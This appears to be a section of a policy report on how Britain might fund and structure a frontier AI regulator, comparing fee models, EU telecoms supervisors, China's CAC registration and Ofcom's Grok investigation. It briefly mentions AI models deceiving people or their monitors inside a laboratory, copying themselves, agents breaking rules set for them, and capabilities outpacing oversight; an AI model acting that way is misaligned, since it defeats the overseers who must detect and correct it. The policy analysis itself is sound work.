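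Either version of the salary Thomas proposes would require a change in American law. Congress lets financial regulators pay more than the normal civil service scale, but Thomas doubts that it would ever let civil servants earn $1 million. He sees this as an advantage of an SRO, because its staff would not be civil servants. FINRA, an SRO supervised by the SEC, has a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Lawfare.

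### Developer fees, a compute levy or taxes

Ofcom's new fees for online safety are the closest model for charging AI developers. Companies with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million from regulated services will all pay the same percentage of that revenue, unless their UK revenue is below £10 million. Ofcom has indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. It may recover only its costs.

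A similar rate could pay for the $164 million regulator. Anthropic's annualised revenue is about $68 billion, and in 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion and Meta about $200 billion. A fee of 0.025% on the three companies' total revenue would raise about $167 million. Alphabet would pay 60% of that, mostly because of its advertising business. A laboratory with no sales, such as the hypothetical Corrie Labs, would pay nothing. Charging each developer a share of its spending on AI would be fairer and would include Corrie.

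Companies that fund a regulator may expect favourable treatment in return. The risk is smaller when the law sets the fee, because a developer cannot withhold it after a decision it dislikes. The regulator might still be lenient with its largest payer if it feared losing the income, so the statute should let it recover any shortfall from the other developers.

Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to customers. If customers spent $300 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of about 0.055% would raise the $164 million. No single developer would have much influence over the money, and the levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines. He would put upper and lower limits on the rate in the statute, so that neither the SRO nor its supervisor could set the budget too low or too high.

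The levy would be harder to administer. Google runs many of its models in its own data centres, so officials would have to set a price for computing power that was never sold. They would also have to separate AI from ordinary cloud computing. A hospital running a small open model would help pay for the supervision of companies that pose far greater risks. A direct fee is simpler because there are so few large developers.

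Annual appropriations spread the cost across all taxpayers and let elected legislators review the regulator's work. They suit a new body whose needs are uncertain, as Obernolte found with CAISI. But a regulator that depended on them could lose its staff in a shutdown, and a developer could try to weaken it by lobbying a few members of the committees that set its budget.

Congress could start with an appropriation and then let the regulator spend its fees without yearly approval. The Supreme Court upheld a permanent funding arrangement of this sort for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. Within a year, Trump's new acting head of the bureau had declined to request its next instalment of funding. A president who cannot cut the regulator's budget may still appoint someone who won't use it, so an AI statute should make the fee automatic and require a minimum level of spending on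 testing.

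## Communications regulators that already supervise AI

The quickest way to give a British AI regulator Ofcom's protections would be to give the job to Ofcom. Several countries have already given AI duties to a telecoms or media regulator, and their record is the most direct evidence of whether the idea works. So far these regulators have mostly carried on with their old jobs, and catastrophic risk is not the main concern of any of them. European telecoms offices check products on sale, China's internet regulator looks for forbidden content, and Ofcom looks for illegal images.

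### Telecoms regulators under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires each EU country to name at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale. Several countries have chosen a telecoms regulator for this role or plan to.

| Country | Regulator | Its other work | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Telecoms, post, energy and railways | Main supervisor, under a bill that the cabinet approved in February 2026 |
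| Netherlands | Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) | Radio spectrum and digital networks | Joint coordinator with the data protection authority, as the two proposed in 2024 |
| Czech Republic | Czech Telecommunication Office | Telecoms and post | Main supervisor, chosen by the government in 2025 |
| Finland | Traficom | Transport and communications | National contact point and one of several supervisors |
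| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Telecoms and post | Main supervisor |

The Bundesnetzagentur and the RDI are sensible choices to supervise AI because they already take faulty radio equipment off the market. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority has similar powers over software that ranks job applicants. It can demand the supplier's documents, test the product, inspect the source code if other checks are not enough, and order the supplier to fix or withdraw the product.

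So far these regulators have had little to enforce beyond some of the Act's transparency rules and its bans on practices such as social scoring. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the duties on high-risk uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The Bundesnetzagentur has about 3,000 staff, but nearly all work on matters other than AI. In July 2025 it opened a help desk for companies unsure whether the Act applies to them, which is useful but very different from supervising a frontier developer.

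### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The Act leaves general-purpose models, which include frontier models, to the European Commission and its AI Office. A developer usually releases the same model in all 27 EU countries, and few national regulators could hire people able to test it, so lawmakers centralised the work in Brussels. If the Bundesnetzagentur were investigating a recruitment tool and could not get what it needed to know about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

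Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access through an interface or, if necessary, to the source code.
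3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer.

A panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, so an investigation can start even if officials have not noticed the problem.

These powers go well beyond those any national telecoms office has over frontier models, but they apply only to products on the European market. If the Commission ordered an American developer to withdraw a model, European customers would lose access, but the developer could keep using it internally in California.

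The Commission may also be slow. Four months is too short to judge its new powers, but it took two years to issue its first fine, of €120 million, in the case it opened against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within weeks of the fine, the US State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. The AI Office is a department of the Commission and has no independence from it, so the commissioners who would decide whether to fine an American developer also have to protect Europe's trade with the United States.

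### China's registration system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices what people publish online. Rules it issued with six other government bodies extended this work to generative AI in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and file the results with the CAC's local office, which examines them and passes them to the national office.

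The process is officially a registration, but it works as prior approval because the company has to wait for the CAC before launching. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to the general public until the end of August. By November 2025 more than 600 services had completed the process.

A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for. Most concern political content, discrimination, business ethics and other people's rights. Each company must write at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers then put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

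Those pass marks might be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be far too low for help with weapons. A model could pass while helping with one in twenty of the requests it should refuse.

The document also directs companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test for any of these. A voluntary framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025 covers these dangers at greater length. The 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the Chinese public, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

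The CAC puts hundreds of services through a compulsory check before launch, which solves an administrative problem that worries Western drafters. The check mainly covers content, so a frontier regulator could borrow the procedure but would need to use different tests and start them earlier.

In July 2023, India's telecoms regulator recommended a separate, independent statutory authority for AI and data, to cover every sector. The government did not create one. Its November 2025 guidelines instead rely on existing laws and regulators, with a committee to coordinate them and an AI safety institute to give technical advice. Britain divides the work similarly, and its experience with one chatbot shows where such an arrangement leaves gaps.

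### Ofcom, chatbots and Grok

Ministers introduced the Online Safety Bill eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and the resulting Act does not fit chatbots well. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that only answers the person using it may fall outside the Act.

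In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. It cited "deeply concerning reports" that people were using Grok to create and share undressed images of others and sexualised images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom could investigate X because users share images there, but it said in February that it could not investigate the creation of images on the separate Grok service. That month the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

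Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) appeared in October, nine months after the Grok investigation began. It also covered X's first quarterly report to Ofcom on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist material. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, X was reviewing users' complaints faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts. Regular figures like these are useful, and a frontier AI regulator could ask developers for similar figures on how often their agents break the rules set for them.

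Ofcom has made rules as well as conducting investigations. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures apply to platforms in general, so they should still be useful when people move from Grok to another tool.

Ofcom's officials think its powers are too slow for emergencies. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's online safety director Oliver Griffiths explains that Ofcom can start seeking a court order against a site only while the site is still breaking the rules. Even an interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take interim action when there is an urgent and serious risk of harm. An AI regulator with only Ofcom's present powers would have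 no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's emergency order.

The wider results are also discouraging so far. Ofcom research found that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect. The chair cited this research in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the Lords. Nine months may be too short for a fair test, and companies might have done worse without the Act. A frontier regulator would have more trouble finding out whether its rules worked, because it could not count catastrophes the way Ofcom could measure children's exposure, by asking them what they had seen.

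The Grok case also began with images that the public could see. Users would not see a model deceive the people monitoring it inside a laboratory, so they would not complain to Ofcom.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Parliament has looked at that problem more closely than any British regulator. On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee, whose members come from three parties, published its report five weeks later.

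The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Ofcom already has powers similar to the ones needed to fill some of these gaps, although most of those powers apply only to online services or telecoms.

| Gap the committee found | Nearest thing Ofcom has |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of the harms and level of risk that are acceptable | Codes of practice, but Parliament decides which harms they cover |
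| 2. No legal power to get access to models | Information notices and remote viewing of an online service's systems |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Reports by a skilled person at the company's expense |
| 4. Too little control over training, internal deployment and containment | Nothing for AI; the telecoms security duty covers operators' internal systems |
| 5. No requirement for safety evidence before release | Online services must reassess their risks before a significant change, but need no approval |
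| 6. No mandatory incident reports | Reports from telecoms operators |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Court orders against online services; direct suspension of telecoms providers |
| 8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nothing |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing for victims of a frontier model |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Workers can already report wrongdoing to Ofcom with legal protection |

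Parliament could fill the second, third, sixth and seventh gaps largely by adapting clauses that Ofcom already uses. The first, fourth and eighth matter most for catastrophic risk, but they are harder to fill because communications law has few provisions to copy. Without a rule on internal deployment, a regulator with good investigators could establish exactly what had happened in a laboratory and still be unable to show that the company had broken the law.

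The committee thinks that no single type of law would be enough. It describes five approaches that may all be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for the public;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

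A regulator would mostly enforce the first two approaches. The duty to prevent harm resembles the general duties in the Online Safety Act and telecoms security law, and would cover even dangers nobody had thought to write a rule for. Digital rights help people after an algorithm has treated them unfairly, but would do little for the victims of an engineered epidemic. Criminal law already covers most people who would use a model to kill, so the fourth approach adds less than it seems to, except where it lets the police act earlier.

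The fifth approach reflects Britain's main weakness, which is that most leading developers are outside its jurisdiction. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention, which it wants Britain to pursue while chairing the G20 in 2027.

The committee says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. It also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and specialist staff that AISI's work has depended on. These points favour giving a separate statutory regulator the power to order access or stop a model, so that AISI can keep developers' trust.

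Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

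The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for a regulator's role. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it describes the technical practices that developers most urgently need, including during a model's development, but adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes the best practices will later inform formal standards, which a regulator could enforce if Parliament had created one by then.

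A second parliamentary committee wants a single AI regulator with a much wider remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators handle some AI harms but no body coordinates them. The committee's concerns include facial recognition, biased profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. These harms are happening now and produce complaints, so a regulator responsible for both these harms and catastrophes could easily spend most of its time on the complaints. That would be reasonable for an equality regulator, but it would be a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

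### The government's position

Ministers have moved towards regulating AI but have not committed to a regulator. In mid-September a government spokesperson said the government should not assume that the existing framework "will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). By then OpenAI had backed binding British requirements for the few organisations that build the most capable models. A week after the spokesperson's comment, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the Commons committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

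Narayan was more sceptical at the Labour Party conference. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law prevents companies from training a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the material's owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, a model trained in California or Hangzhou could still harm people in Britain.

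The government has also rejected an outright ban on superintelligence, saying it was not the right approach. It was responding to more than 70 MPs and peers who had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill from Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Burnham's tone changed on 30 November, when he read senior MPs a letter from AISI. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham also told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

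The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

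The second and third guardrails correspond closely to gaps the committee found. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be embedded in AI laboratories. The first guardrail is less definite because it does not specify who would step in or under what legal power.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover some AI developers as suppliers. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He did not announce an AI bill or a new regulator.

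Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Burnham how far the laboratories would accept these principles, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about the pace. Even if they are worried, the companies can still decide what to redact. A regulator with information powers could read the full version and decide how much of it the public should see.

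### Extending Ofcom or building a new regulator

If the government does legislate, it will have to choose between giving the work to Ofcom and creating a new regulator. The main American bills would set up a new regulator rather than use the FCC.

The first argument for Ofcom is that an existing regulator can prepare before legislation passes, which a new body cannot easily do. Ministers confirmed in December 2020 that Ofcom would regulate online safety, nearly three years before the Online Safety Act passed, so it could hire staff and prepare drafts while Parliament was still debating. Ofcom itself was set up under a short Act of March 2002 and took over from its predecessors 21 months later, at the end of 2003.

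Ofcom also has lawyers and investigators who regularly use the powers that an AI regulator would need. They know how to write an information notice that a company cannot evade, how to protect trade secrets and how to defend a decision on appeal. A new regulator supervising only a handful of companies might bring one serious case every few years, so its staff would gain this experience slowly, and its first case could be its most important.

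An established regulator given a difficult new job may still start slowly. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people, Parliament put a new Building Safety Regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive, which had long experience of dangerous workplaces. Decisions on plans for tall buildings were supposed to take 12 weeks, but many took more than 30. The Executive's reputation and inspectors did not make up for a shortage of people who could assess complicated buildings. The government moved the regulator into a separate body in January 2026.

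Ofcom would have a similar shortage of expertise in frontier models, although AISI could supply the testing whichever body Parliament chose. The need for expertise is therefore a weaker argument for a new regulator in Britain than in a country without such an institute. The regulator's leaders would still need to know enough to challenge AISI's advice, and appointing a new board with that knowledge would be easier than adding one or two specialists to Ofcom's.

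The stronger argument against giving Ofcom responsibility for frontier AI is that its board might not pay it enough attention. The board already oversees broadcasting, phone networks, the postal service and online services, all of which produce a steady flow of complaints. Frontier AI might produce very few until something went badly wrong, so a board that divided its time according to public pressure would neglect it without anyone deciding to.

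Ofcom's current work would also make it harder to get the American help that a British frontier regulator would need, because that work has led to a dispute with 4chan and complaints about censorship from the US government. The two governments could cooperate more easily on biological weapons or stolen model weights if the British agency involved had no role in policing speech.

In a single law, the EU let countries extend existing regulators to check AI products, which suits bodies that already test equipment, and created a new office for models that could pose a risk to the whole EU. Spain set up a new agency even for the national work. None of these bodies has a long enough record to prove that its design is better, but the EU divided the work according to the skills each job needs, and Britain could do the same. Ofcom would keep responsibility for chatbots that produce illegal content,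 while a small new regulator would supervise frontier developers.

The new regulator would still take time to set up. In the meantime, Parliament could give Ofcom a temporary power to demand information and incident reports from frontier developers, and transfer that power to the new body when it was ready. Ofcom has years of practice at collecting both, and could do so without having to decide whether a model was safe.
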